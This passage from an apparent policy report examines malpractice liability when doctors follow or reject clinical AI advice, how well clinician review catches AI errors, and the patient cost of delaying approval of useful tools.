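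Both experiments concern AI that was right or a radiologist who missed something. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested treatment advice instead. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision. The participants were 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The doctors stood in for the medical experts German courts rely on.

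| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Followed | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

Among US adults, having the AI's support added 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the standard dose added 0.29 points whatever the AI advised. A doctor who rejects standard advice gets neither increase. When the AI recommends a non-standard dose, the two effects nearly cancel, which is why Tacconelli and colleagues found no meaningful difference between accepting and rejecting that advice. An earlier study of 2,000 US adults, described by Medical Xpress (2021), found the same pattern, so it seems fairly stable.

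These experiments are better evidence of which decisions increase blame than of how often doctors would lose in court. Participants decided alone after reading a short summary, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and discuss the case. Most claims also settle before trial. Every patient in the scenarios was harmed, so the results don't show how often following or rejecting the advice would cause harm.

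In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 US mock jurors divided fault among a victim, an AI system, its user and the organisation that deployed it. About a third assigned some fault to the AI. When the researchers told them that an AI system can't legally bear fault, they often reassigned that share to the victim and the user.

The American Medical Association wants to move liability away from doctors. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) describes its framework for dividing responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems. The association also objects to contract terms that protect vendors from the cost of claims. In November 2026 it went further and called for laws to shield doctors who use AI as intended, according to *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability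 insurance, and hospitals or vendors to be responsible for harm from tools they require doctors to use.

A liability shield would reduce the pressure on clinicians to agree with the software, but it could also weaken their incentive to check its advice. It would leave injured patients without compensation unless someone else had to pay, so the insurance requirement matters as much as the shield.

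### Is a clinician's review enough?

The FDA's fourth test and the EU's oversight article are both based on the assumption that a clinician who can review the output will catch many of its errors. The evidence in earlier sections partly supports this assumption. Swedish doctors corrected about 60% of wrong ECG diagnoses, but students given faulty prescribing alerts missed most of the dangerous drugs, even though they could easily have checked. Explanations are meant to make review possible, but they restored little of the accuracy that clinicians lost when they used biased models.

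Suppose a tool is wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients and clinicians catch about 60% of the errors, the Swedish rate. They would miss about 40. A regulator would expect them to miss none if it treated review as a complete safeguard, and would expect all 100 errors to remain if it ignored review. That difference is large enough to justify measuring the catch rate for each tool. An experiment with known errors and a few dozen clinicians would give a rough estimate and cost far less than a trial with patients.

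Human review seems to work better when it is the reviewer's main task. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved more than half of them, bringing the total to 84%. They were making coverage decisions and were not fitting the reviews in between patients.

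The law can also discourage careful review. If jurors punish doctors for overruling software, doctors have a reason to agree with it. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), all ten doctors interviewed worried about relying on AI without thinking critically, which could itself be negligent. One also worried about the legal effect of documenting whether they had accepted or rejected the AI's advice, although hospitals need those records to investigate errors.

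### What does delay cost?

Strict rules can also harm patients by delaying useful tools. In the Swedish MASAI trial, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than screening without it. At that rate, delaying AI by a year in a programme that screens a million women annually would mean about 1,400 fewer cancers found at screening. Some of those cancers might never have needed treatment, and nobody yet knows how many deaths the delay would cause. Slow approval may also lead doctors to use general-purpose chatbots that no regulator has assessed for clinical use.

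Another argument for restraint is legal. Congress deliberately excluded some decision support from FDA control by law, and Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* reports that Senator Bill Cassidy considered the 2022 guidance an unacceptable departure from that law.

How much delay is worthwhile depends on how many tools are harmful and how soon anyone would notice. Suppose ten new tools are awaiting a six-month review. Seven would each prevent ten serious injuries a month, and three would each cause ten. Delaying the seven good tools allows 7 × 10 × 6 = 420 injuries that they would have prevented. If the review catches all three harmful tools, it prevents 30 injuries for every month they would have stayed in use. The review is therefore worthwhile if hospitals would have taken more than 14 months to discover the problem.

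With good monitoring, hospitals might discover a harmful tool much sooner, and lighter review before launch would be the better policy. But hospitals used Epic's original sepsis model for about three years before the Michigan researchers published their validation. The US is now relaxing its checks before launch for some tools and ending record-software makers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. Together, these changes make it more likely that a harmful tool would stay in use for a long time.
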